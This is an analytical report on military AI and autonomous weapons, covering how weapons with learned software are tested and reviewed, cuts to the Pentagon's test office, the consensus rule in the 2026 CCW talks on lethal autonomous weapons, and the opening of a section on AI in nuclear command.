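| United States | Some use reported in Iran, with no known link to civilian deaths | The campaign against Iran; AI's exact part at Minab is unclear | Kabul, 2021 |
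| Russia | One reported case with civilian deaths, July 2026 | Little public evidence | Kherson and nearby towns |
| Israel | None in the accounts of Lavender and The Gospel | Gaza | Not separated from AI-assisted strikes in public records |
| China | No recent combat | No recent combat | No recent combat |

Almost all the civilian deaths described here fall outside the first column, the only one that a treaty on LAWS would cover.

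A government's position on new rules is a poor guide to its conduct. The United States, Russia and Israel all say that existing law is enough, but UN investigators accuse Russian and American forces of different wrongs. They say Russian operators attacked people they could see were civilians, and American forces recklessly failed to check a building. Formal commitments are also a poor guide. Russia and China are parties to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out in detail the duty to take precautions, while the United States and Israel are not.

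It is also impossible to say whether treaty supporters behave better, because few of them are fighting a major war. Ukraine is fighting one, and it is open to a new protocol while using drones that can select their own targets.

The number of people who check targets and the time they have are probably better indicators of the danger to civilians than legal doctrine is. American legal doctrine changed little between 2022 and 2026, but by the end of that period almost no staff were left to apply it to civilian harm. Outsiders know about the staff losses because officials spoke to reporters, which is much riskier in Russia or China.

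Openness has not yet led to accountability, however. In October 2026, the Pentagon intended to withhold its report on the Minab school strike until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it. Officials say the report has been nearly complete for months, but the 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing.

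## Testing and legal review before a weapon is used

Before the strike on the school in Minab, some American staff expected their targeting software to flag outdated intelligence, although its makers may not have designed it to do that. Testing should show people what a system can do before they rely on it. This is harder with software that learns from examples, because no engineer wrote the rules it uses to tell an army truck from a farmer's truck, so nobody can check them by reading them.

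### What testers do

Verification checks whether a weapon meets its written specification. If a munition must abandon its search after 30 minutes, testers confirm that it does so every time, even after a fault in its clock. They measure target recognition as a percentage, by showing the software images or sensor recordings. The score means little if the software was trained on the same material. The US Department of Defense's manual for testers, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), therefore calls for a separate set of test data that the developers never see. This set must share no examples with the training data and must include unfamiliar conditions.

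Validation tests whether the complete weapon works in realistic conditions, with its own sensors and a trained crew. Engineers often compress software to fit a drone's small computer, and the compressed version may behave differently from the laboratory version. Under the manual, testers also assess whether users can predict what a system will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and react in time. This may be the most important trial for decision-support software, because testing Maven's software alone would not have revealed its users' mistaken expectations of it. The manual applies to such software, apparently unlike Directive 3000.09.

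Testers also try to deceive the weapon. An enemy may build decoys, hide vehicles under nets or change their appearance to confuse the software. An enemy may also corrupt the data the software learns from, known as data poisoning. The manual requires trials against both kinds of attack, but testers can only try the tricks they think of.

Testing starts again after an update. The Department of Defense directive requires testers to check that a change has not degraded critical safety features, and to watch for changes in the operating environment that call for new tests. Retraining needs particular care because training the software to recognise a new vehicle can change how it classifies the old ones. Even the same training data can produce different models on different runs.

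The 2024 manual leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because the test procedures for them were not mature. Generative AI includes language models such as Claude, which Maven uses. Other Pentagon offices also issue guidance on testing, so the model may still have been tested.

### Why a good result does not carry over

Machine-learning software uses whatever features separated its training examples, including ones that people would ignore. If most of the army trucks in its training images were on dirt tracks and most of the civilian lorries were on tarmac, it may have learned to tell them apart partly by the road surface. That cue disappears when snow covers the ground. The Department of Defense manual warns that AI models commonly have "high but difficult-to-anticipate dependencies" on operating conditions.

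Results can also worsen in a new place even when the software works exactly as before. A hypothetical munition, for example, might attack 95 per cent of the army trucks it encounters and misidentify 1 per cent of civilian vehicles as army trucks.

| | Road near the front | Market town |
|---|---|---|
| Army trucks seen | 100 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles seen | 100 | 2,000 |
| Army trucks attacked | 95 | 19 |
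| Civilian vehicles attacked | 1 | 20 |
| Share of attacks that hit civilian vehicles | 1% | 51% |

Both error rates are the same in the town, but it has far more civilian vehicles to mistake for targets, so about half the attacks there are wrong. A test report that gives only the share of correct attacks near the front would badly mislead a commander in the town.

### How many trials are enough

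If a weapon fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When testers see no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the highest *p* that would still give that result at least 5 per cent of the time. This is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

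Sixty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 20. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if the weapon fails once. Even a weapon that fails only once in 10,000 uses has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high, since an army that launched 10,000 such munitions could expect ten failures.

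The trials also have to be independent and include objects the weapon might mistake for targets. Flying past the same twenty trucks 3,000 times in one afternoon does not give 3,000 independent results, and a flight over empty fields can't show whether the weapon mistakes a bus for a truck. If testers spread 3,000 error-free trials evenly over ten kinds of terrain and weather, each kind gets 300, which is enough to show an error rate below 1 in 100. An army that fights mostly in one of those settings can rely only on those 300 trials, which give weaker assurance than 3,000 would.

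An update in principle resets the number of trials, *n*, to zero, because the earlier trials tested a different version. Engineers may be right to argue that the change was small and the old results still count, but that is a judgement about the software, not a test result. At 50 flights a day, 3,000 trials take 60 days, so a maker that updated its drone every month would replace each version before finishing the tests. Simulation is much faster and lets testers explore rare or dangerous situations. But the bound on the failure rate then applies to the simulator, and testers need live trials to find out how closely the simulator matches the field.

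A deeper problem on a new battlefield is that the formula assumes the trials fairly represent the conditions in which forces will use the weapon, but an enemy will look for conditions in which it fails. If one decoy design fools the munition every time, the failure rate near those decoys is close to 100 per cent, however many trials the munition passed without them.

Armies accept many ordinary weapons after far fewer firings, since engineers can usually predict how a shell or a fuse will behave from its materials and parts. They cannot yet predict the mistakes of learned software in the same way, so they depend more on trials.

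The American directive sets no maximum failure rate. It calls for failures to be rare and mild enough to be "acceptable" while the weapon still does its job, and it leaves minimum reliability standards to a senior official. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, pointed out that the latest version had softened its wording, from requiring tests to "ensure" that a weapon works as intended to requiring them to "provide sufficient confidence" that it does. The newer wording is more accurate, because no finite number of trials can guarantee how learned software will behave.

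### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol binds more than 170 states, including Britain, France, Germany, China and Russia. China joined in 1983 and the Soviet Union in 1989. In 2019 Russia withdrew its acceptance of the protocol's fact-finding commission but remained a party to the protocol.

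The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and reviews weapons under its own policy. The Department of Defense directive requires lawyers to review the purchase or modification of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Covering modifications is important for software, because a government could otherwise claim that a retrained weapon is not a new one. The American government can change this policy on its own, whereas China or Russia would have to leave the protocol to end its duty to review weapons.

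The treaty duty to review weapons is weak in practice. Article 36 does not say who must carry out the review or what evidence they need, and does not require states to publish anything. Only a minority of the parties are known to have a regular procedure. Britain has published a description of its procedure, and the American directives are public. China and Russia are not known to have published anything comparable, so outsiders cannot tell how, or how often, they meet a duty both have accepted.

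Lawyers reviewing a munition with learned software need test results to judge whether a commander can direct it at military targets, whereas they already know roughly what a rifle bullet does. If every trial took place in open country, they have little basis for approving the munition's use in towns. A favourable review covers only the weapon itself, and an officer can still use it unlawfully.

This dependence on testing makes short deadlines risky. ExecutiveGov reported that Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026 called for legal reviews of these weapons within 10 days of lawyers receiving the necessary information. Ten days may be enough to read a test report, but not to order more trials if the report leaves a question open. In the memo, Hegseth also told the services not to repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new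 risk, according to a Pentagon release that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer published as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This avoids needless work when the conditions match, but an interceptor that is safe over a desert base may not be safe over a suburb, and officials might describe both as the same use.

### Test rules in other countries

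The American directive requires realistic testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those that do not need senior approval. Few governments have published anything so detailed.

Britain's working rules on AI in defence call for testing throughout a system's life. Cole and Wilkinson call for mandatory testing, which suggests they do not think these rules guarantee it. Under NATO's principle of reliability, which is almost the same as the Pentagon's, each AI application should have well-defined uses, and forces should test it for those uses throughout its life.

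China's armed forces have had general regulations on equipment testing since February 2022. These provide for performance tests, operational tests and further assessment once equipment is in service, broadly the same sequence as in the United States. Official summaries do not include a maximum failure rate for AI weapons. Chinese military researchers have written about AI that is hard to explain, lacks realistic combat data and is easy to deceive. Their articles suggest that the Chinese military knows about these problems and has its own reasons to care about them.

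Russia has said less about how it tests autonomous weapons, although trials could support its claim that they reduce errors. Russia considers existing law sufficient, and that law includes Article 36, so its case against new rules depends partly on reviews that nobody outside Russia can examine.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The American military services run their own tests, and a separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks those tests. Congress created the office in 1983 after embarrassing and sometimes deadly weapons failures, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO. The office wrote the 2024 manual on AI and approves operational test plans for major programmes and others on its oversight list.

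In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The article put the previous staff at 94, including 82 civilians. Later reports give 126 authorised civilian posts, which may include vacancies. The posts listed in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, add up to 89 before the order, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026, about half the original number.

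The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons besides the lack of staff. The gap in oversight is widest among programmes that use a faster route to buy and field weapons. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these, but by February 2026 it covered only 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's own staff warned that the services could use fast routes to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law requires. Cheap autonomous drones are likely candidates for such routes.

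Directive 3000.09 still requires tests for a weapon that is not on the list, but the test office no longer has to approve the test plan. The service that wants the weapon can therefore design the tests and judge the results itself.

GAO found that the reorganisation had simplified some procedures, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The auditors warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", but did not identify a weapon that had already caused harm, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). When Hegseth announced the cuts, former officials said that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight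 office* (2025). But CBS News quoted Robert Behler, who ran the office in Trump's first term, as doubting that 30 people could do everything the law requires of it.

On 30 July 2026 the office's new director, Amy Henninger, removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from the public website. The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since a report on what confuses a weapon could help an adversary exploit that weakness. But the law requires the Pentagon to publish these reports online, as Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) noted, and removing only the sensitive passages would have hidden much less.

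Combat may replace part of the testing. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October letter by Owen West and Max Strasiser about Project Agincourt, which is preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command. They wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems to expand. Combat is more realistic than any trial because the enemy's deceptions are genuine, but a weapon that fails there may kill civilians, and the force that launched it may never find out. Combat records can show whether a drone usually destroys tanks, but they are much less reliable for counting the vehicles it hit by mistake.

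### Are test standards easier to agree than limits on use?

The Political Declaration of 2023 asks governments to test military AI rigorously for its intended uses and throughout its life. It also asks them to monitor systems that keep learning, to make sure critical safety features have not degraded.

The REAIM (2026) outcome document invites governments to include testing in their doctrine and purchasing, to certify systems where appropriate, and to link each system to the uses they have tested it for. Under the document, governments should also conduct legal reviews, but only in line with their existing obligations and national procedures, so a state outside Additional Protocol I takes on no new duty. The document acknowledges that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it.

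By July 2026, 45 states had endorsed it, according to the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Foreign Ministry. They include 28 of the 35 Western states, but not the United States, New Zealand, Poland, Slovakia or the three Baltic states.

| State | Party to Additional Protocol I | Endorsed REAIM's 2026 document |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France, Germany, Ukraine | Yes | Yes |
| Turkey, Pakistan | No | Yes |
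| China, Russia | Yes | No |
| United States, Israel, India, Iran | No | No |

Regime type explains little of this. China and Russia have accepted a legal duty of review that the United States has not, and none of the three endorsed the voluntary document. A state's willingness to endorse testing in one forum is a poor guide to its commitments in another.

Testing still looks easier to agree on than limits on use, because no commander wants a weapon that attacks his own side and a duty to test does not by itself forbid any weapon. The July 2026 draft of the Elements text called for testing in realistic and varied environments, and the ICRC urged states to keep that passage. The draft also required LAWS to be adequately predictable and reliable, but states later removed both words.

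States so far agree on the principle of testing but not on a standard. None of these texts specifies how many trials are enough, who should run them or what failure rate is too high. A precise standard would soon become a limit on use. For example, a rule that forces may use weapons only in tested conditions would bar them from using a munition in towns if they had tested it only in open country. A government that rejects limits on where LAWS may operate would have the same reasons to reject that rule.

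Common testing methods are more promising than common pass marks because governments could agree on them without revealing how any weapon performed. These methods could cover how to keep test data away from developers, how to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, and which updates need new trials. REAIM already encourages governments to share their methods of legal review where national security allows. Shared methods would be especially useful to countries that buy weapons abroad, because Article 36 applies to purchases too, and a buyer who never sees the training data needs some way to judge the seller's claims.

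## How the consensus rule shaped the Geneva talks

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties to the CCW agreed in 2013 to discuss LAWS, held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, and then set up the GGE, which has met every year since. By the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, 40 countries wanted new law, but the conference could not agree to negotiate it. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible. An American proposal to spend two years on a voluntary code of conduct also won little support, and the parties settled for ten more days of talks in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures". In 2023 they asked the group to formulate by consensus the elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", and to report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. Stop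 Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* called this a long-winded way of saying that the group would keep gathering ideas. But after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group had a text that no party rejected, though many had wanted a much stronger one.

### From the July draft to the September report

The group's Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft report on 7 July 2026 and a revised draft on 3 September, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). The group adopted the final report on 4 September, though some accounts give the date as 5 September because delegates stopped the official clock on Friday evening and worked into the night.

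The table below uses the paragraph numbers from the July draft, which changed in later versions. The middle column draws mainly on the ICRC's paper on that draft. The last column draws on Human Rights Watch and on the Chair's summary at a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

| Subject (July paragraph) | Before the last day | Final report |
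|---|---|---|
| Characterisation of LAWS (25) | A working definition based on what a system can do | Still there |
| Prohibitions on use (31–33) | Include LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires | Still there in substance |
| Manufacturing and other issues (34) | In the July draft, but the Chair cut it on 3 September | Gone |
| Human judgement and control (36) | A requirement with four practical measures | Requirement still there, with some measures |
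| Human review of targets | A person reviews targets that AI has identified before an attack | Gone |
| Predictability and reliability (39) | A requirement | Gone |
| Traceability and explainability (39) | A requirement | Gone, but people must be able to understand a system's use and expected effects |
| Ethics | A reference to ethical considerations | Gone |
| Design and development | Several references | Gone |
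| Applicable law | International law in general | IHL, according to Human Rights Watch |

Several attempts to narrow the characterisation failed. The Chair kept it separate from the rest of the debate in the last two days, and on 3 September he asked delegates to leave it alone while he worked on it.

The main prohibition also survived, probably because governments can accept it without giving up any lawful weapon. IHL already forbids an attack whose effects the attacker cannot limit.

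Paragraph 34 was deleted even though many states wanted it. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair told delegates that some of them refused the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. The softer "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. No verb satisfied everyone, so he deleted the paragraph and suggested that future negotiations might return to it. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Austria said the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other issues. States later removed the references to design and development as well, so the remaining prohibitions appear to restrict only the use of these weapons. The final text still provides for legal reviews, which can stop a weapon before an army receives it, but Turkey stated for the record that each state would conduct them according to its own obligations.

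The requirement of human control survived strong opposition. Israel, Russia and the United States rejected the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia called it subjective, and the United States said it was a new term and not a requirement of international humanitarian law. Australia, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Germany, Ireland and Britain supported it. By the last day of the 2026 session, the wording was "control and human judgment". At least one of the practical measures also remained, since Turkey put on record that evening its view that the measure did not rule out autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised beforehand.

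### What the last day removed

Most of the other losses came in a closed session on 4 September. The Washington Post reported, according to the Indian news agency IANS, that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document. The UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. The two delegations removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", the provision on ethics and the requirement that humans review targets. Human Rights Watch also names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, and says explainability and traceability were lost too.

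The Post relied on three people familiar with the discussions and documents it had seen. The US State Department and the Russian Foreign Ministry did not answer its questions. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty. But Austria, which took part in the session, told the preparatory meeting a few days later that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

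Delegation size may have mattered. Russia and the United States each brought about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number that many other countries brought. A small delegation that has worked since morning cannot easily check every legal amendment at midnight, and under a deadline it may let one pass that it would have opposed the day before.

The review of targets would have been the most concrete rule in the text, but its effect would have depended on the wording. LAWS select targets without human intervention, so requiring a review of every target before every attack would have amounted to a ban on using them. Requiring a review of target types during planning would have been much milder. The Post's description fits either version. Neither Russia nor the United States would have accepted the stricter one, since both want to keep the option of weapons that attack without a person's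 approval.

People can forecast what a predictable weapon will do, and a reliable one does it consistently. A traceable system leaves records that investigators can use to reconstruct an attack, and an explainable one lets people say why it chose a particular target. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) records that participants in an online consultation in January 2026 noticed that language on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing from the text. That language was back by July. On 3 September the Chair acknowledged that some delegations did not consider the terms part of agreed law, and he tried to keep them by adding explanations.

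The American delegate had called his concern that day technical, arguing that a text should state legal principles accurately and make clear when something is not one. That is a fair reason to avoid presenting explainability as an existing duty under IHL, but a weak reason to delete it. Portugal had pointed out the same day that the group was not codifying law, so the text could have recommended explainability without calling it an obligation. The Pentagon itself adopted "traceable" and "reliable" as two of its five ethical principles for AI in 2020, so the American objection was presumably to an international standard, as with "control".

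The remaining requirement is that people can understand how a LAWS will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. This understanding helps a commander, but it does not replace reliability. A munition that mistakes one bus in twenty for an army truck would be unreliable even if the commander knew its error rate.

The narrower legal scope matters outside war because IHL applies only in armed conflict, while human rights law also governs police and border guards. The ICRC had warned that armed autonomous systems built to attack people might be used in law enforcement. On human control, the Chair's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is wider than IHL but still leaves out peacetime policing.

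### How a veto pulls a text towards the least willing state

On 3 September Switzerland called the revised draft a minimum basis for moving forward and Brazil said any further dilution would be untenable, but both accepted a much weaker text a day later.

Under a consensus rule, the least willing party limits how strict an agreement can be. Suppose every possible text has a place on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 10 (a strict treaty), and each government likes a text less the further it is from the point that government prefers. A government that prefers 1 will accept anything up to 2, because 2 is no further from 1 than 0 is. If the other 127 parties prefer 8, they will accept 2 rather than have no agreement, but nothing stricter can achieve consensus. In this model, the limit is twice the preference of the least willing party, whatever the others want, so there is no agreement if one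 party prefers 0.

In this model, Russia could credibly threaten to block a strong text because it preferred having no text at all, but Switzerland and Brazil preferred a weak text to none and so could not credibly threaten to walk away from one.

The consensus rule also applies to each paragraph separately. If five governments each reject a different paragraph in a text of twenty, the text loses five paragraphs, even though 127 parties support each of them. Vague wording is often the only way to save a disputed paragraph, but even that can fail, as it did with the verb in paragraph 34.

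The model leaves out what happens after a failure. If the 127 can write a treaty somewhere else, blocking them no longer leads to 0, and the reluctant government has to compare a weak text it helped write with a stronger one it had no influence over. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing LAWS in any other forum would be counterproductive. It also welcomed the September report and said it wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions". This suggests Russia sees some value in keeping the subject inside the CCW, and so has a reason to let weak texts pass instead of blocking everything.

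### The Review Conference of November 2026

Supporters of negotiations arrived in Geneva with more backing than ever. By Human Rights Watch's count, the number of states ready to negotiate had grown from 42 in September 2025 to 76 a year later. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, making up 55 per cent of its members. About 130 countries support a binding instrument in principle, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), and 163 had voted in October for a General Assembly resolution on the subject.

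Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within one year. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*.

The conference opened on Monday 16 November and stopped before noon. Russia objected to the role of observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, and blocked the adoption of the agenda. AFP reported that Russia wanted to keep observers out of the debate. The German agency DPA, cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, described a narrower demand that they speak only at the end of the session, and said that no other state supported it. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, moved the talks into informal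 consultations but had no solution six hours later. Russia's representative nevertheless promised him his country's "full, positive and constructive support".

By Wednesday delegates were debating autonomous weapons, and Brazil's representative said that armed forces were already using them and that the rules were late. On Thursday the Russian delegation repeatedly asked for changes to the conference's draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. On Friday Egypt's delegation shouted at the president to protest the exclusion of several non-member countries from the negotiations.

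The talks ran through the night until shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The seven states did not get their negotiating mandate. Instead, the parties gave the GGE two years to work on an instrument.

Reactions to the outcome depended on what people compared it with. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided over the talks, called it a significant step forward in a release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

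### What the mandate leaves open

Under the new mandate, states are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

Thöni said that the conference had chosen another verb because some delegations objected to "negotiate". That verb was "elaborate", though Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives it as "develop". A mandate to "elaborate" can lead to a binding treaty, as it did after the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee in 2019 to elaborate a convention on cybercrime. But that mandate specified a convention, while this one specifies only "an instrument", which could be a protocol, a political declaration or a code of conduct. The failed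 conference of 2021 had used the same verb for "possible measures", so the parties have at least agreed since then that there should be a single document.

The group repeated the 2023 mandate's phrase "without prejudging its nature" in September, when it recommended that the conference endorse the elements. The phrase is not quoted in reports of the November mandate, but that mandate also seems to leave the legal form until after the content is settled. According to Anews, the group may recommend the legal nature of the instrument, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

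The phrase "by consensus" probably matters more than either expression, because it lets any party block the text, the recommendation on its legal form, or both. The next Review Conference is not due until 2031, so an annual meeting of the parties would presumably have to act on whatever the group produces by 2028.

An open mandate can still lead to a treaty. In 2002 the CCW's parties agreed to negotiate an instrument on explosive remnants of war, meaning unexploded and abandoned munitions, without specifying that it would be binding. A year later they adopted it as a binding protocol. The Guardian's statement that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons for 30 years is right only if it excludes this protocol, which is mostly about clearing up after a war. The protocol is a limited precedent because it did not require any military power to give up an important weapon.

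The two-year period is much closer to the seven states' one year than to the American five. But the United States conceded almost nothing on the legal form, which was the more important question.

### Where France, Germany, Britain, China and Iran stood

The Guardian listed Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law. But NPR, as cited by IBTimes UK, listed France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules.

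France and Germany's record fits NPR's account better. Both belonged to the group of 42 in September 2025. Two months later, both signed a joint working paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland submitted on behalf of 44 states, including democracies and autocracies. During the conference, France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics. Diplomats might disagree over whether that was a step towards a treaty or a retreat from one, which may explain the conflicting reports. France and Germany wanted negotiations to begin, but they did not sponsor the seven-state proposal and would probably have accepted less.

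The Guardian's description does fit Britain, which joined neither list. At the preparatory meeting in September, Britain asked for a mandate that would build on the group's results, win broad support and preserve the existing consensus. It did not ask for negotiations or a binding result.

The Guardian described China and Iran as at least willing to accept a new protocol. That is accurate for China in principle, but China did not support negotiating a treaty in 2026. It told the preparatory meeting that it supported the continuous development of rules within the CCW and hoped for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. However, it abstained in the General Assembly in October, and it has long said that it would negotiate a binding instrument only when conditions are mature. There is less evidence for Iran, which also abstained in October and joined neither list. Iran does not appear to be a party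 to the CCW, which would leave it without a veto in Geneva.

### Russian obstruction and American opposition

Russia and the United States both opposed a binding mandate, but diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegates had looked for wording everyone could accept, while Russia had filibustered and had not acted in good faith. The Guardian called Russia's stalling "uniquely obstructive".

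Russia first objected to who could speak and when. Under consensus, objecting to an agenda is as effective as objecting to a treaty, and much easier, because a government does not have to defend a position on the weapons. The objections also took time from other work. Nakamitsu regretted that procedural disagreements had prevented the conference from reviewing how the parties carry out the convention, at a time of growing conflict and civilian casualties.

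Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Russia's complaint about "politically motivated statements" by the European Union gives some support to that suspicion. But Russia also has substantive objections to new restrictions, and it told the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

The American position was open and easier to bargain with. The United States said it wanted a non-binding document and how long it wanted to take. It accepted two years instead of five, but not a commitment to a treaty. It also reported that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week.

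Under the consensus rule, Russia and the United States could each have blocked the seven-state proposal alone. American opposition would have ruled out a binding mandate even if Russia had behaved impeccably. Russia's conduct may even have helped the United States by making it look accommodating while it kept its main demand. Stricter rules of procedure might have kept the first day from being lost, but they would not have changed either government's view of a treaty.

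### A treaty outside the CCW

Governments that want binding rules have twice negotiated them outside the CCW. The first time was after the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines in 1996 but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban, and they completed the treaty in 1997.

Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, came next. In October 2006 Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden asked the Third Review Conference to open negotiations on a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument* reproduces their text. The conference did not agree, so Norway gathered willing governments in Oslo in February 2007, and they adopted a ban in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on that treaty, told The Guardian that states can negotiate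 a treaty in 15 months, the time this one took after the Oslo meeting. Four of the six sponsors in 2006 were also among the seven sponsors in 2026.

Both treaties prohibit the weapons outright, which makes them stricter than anything the CCW was likely to produce. But the United States, Russia, China and India joined neither. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. The landmine treaty had more influence on countries outside it, many of which stopped exporting anti-personnel mines. But it has begun to lose members in eastern Europe, so even a strict treaty depends on governments feeling safe enough to stay in it.

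Taking negotiations outside the CCW can also make agreement inside it harder. After the ban on cluster munitions, states in the CCW went on negotiating a weaker protocol that might have included the big producers. According to UN records, Germany described such a protocol at the 2011 Review Conference as an intermediary step, provided that it was compatible with the ban. Many states that had already banned the weapons opposed the draft because it would have given new legal approval to some cluster munitions. The consensus rule allowed them to block it, and the largest producers were left without any new restrictions.

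The General Assembly can open negotiations on a separate LAWS treaty by a majority vote, or a group of governments can start them on its own, as Norway did. Stop Killer Robots has also pointed to Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a state send the Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. He then asks all the parties for their views and, if a majority (at least 65) agrees, convenes a conference open to all states. The 70 parties that already favour negotiations would be enough. However, Article 8 requires the conference to adopt a new protocol in the same way as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could argue that they still had a veto.

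A treaty without Russia and the United States would do little to protect people in today's wars, because both are using or developing the weapons it would restrict. Autonomous weapons may also be harder to stigmatise than landmines. A mine is recognisable and its victims are easy to photograph, whereas a drone that chose its own target may look exactly like one steered by a pilot.

The case for a separate treaty is that it could influence countries that do not yet have autonomous weapons. Armed drones are cheap and many governments are buying them, so a treaty could shape what they order and what their suppliers build. Waiting until 2028 makes limits harder to agree on, because a government has more reason to oppose them once its army depends on autonomous weapons. The consensus route has an advantage only if the strongest military powers accept rules that change what they do. So far they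 have accepted a text that mostly restates their existing obligations. Other governments can cite it when pressing them to comply, but it doesn't take any weapon out of service.

States can pursue both routes together by continuing in the GGE while preparing a treaty elsewhere, with a date for moving to it if the group fails. In the model above, this would make blocking less attractive to Russia and the United States, and might bring them to accept a stronger text. The threat would be much more credible with the support of France and Germany, because both have large arms industries and fight alongside the United States in NATO. Such alliances need not be an obstacle, since the cluster munitions treaty allows its members to take part in operations with countries that have not joined. But the negotiations that France and Germany supported in 2025 were to take place within the CCW.

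## Nuclear weapons and the understandings between Washington and Beijing

The Geneva talks on LAWS do not cover nuclear command. Several nuclear-armed states have separately promised, in a sentence or two, that people will stay in control of it. On 19 November 2026, while delegates in Geneva were still arguing over a mandate, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China. According to an American minister, they reached a similar understanding about military action in general.

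### Where AI can enter nuclear command

A government that believes it is under nuclear attack has to detect the missiles, work out what is happening, advise its leader, send his orders and launch its own weapons. Software could take over part of each step.

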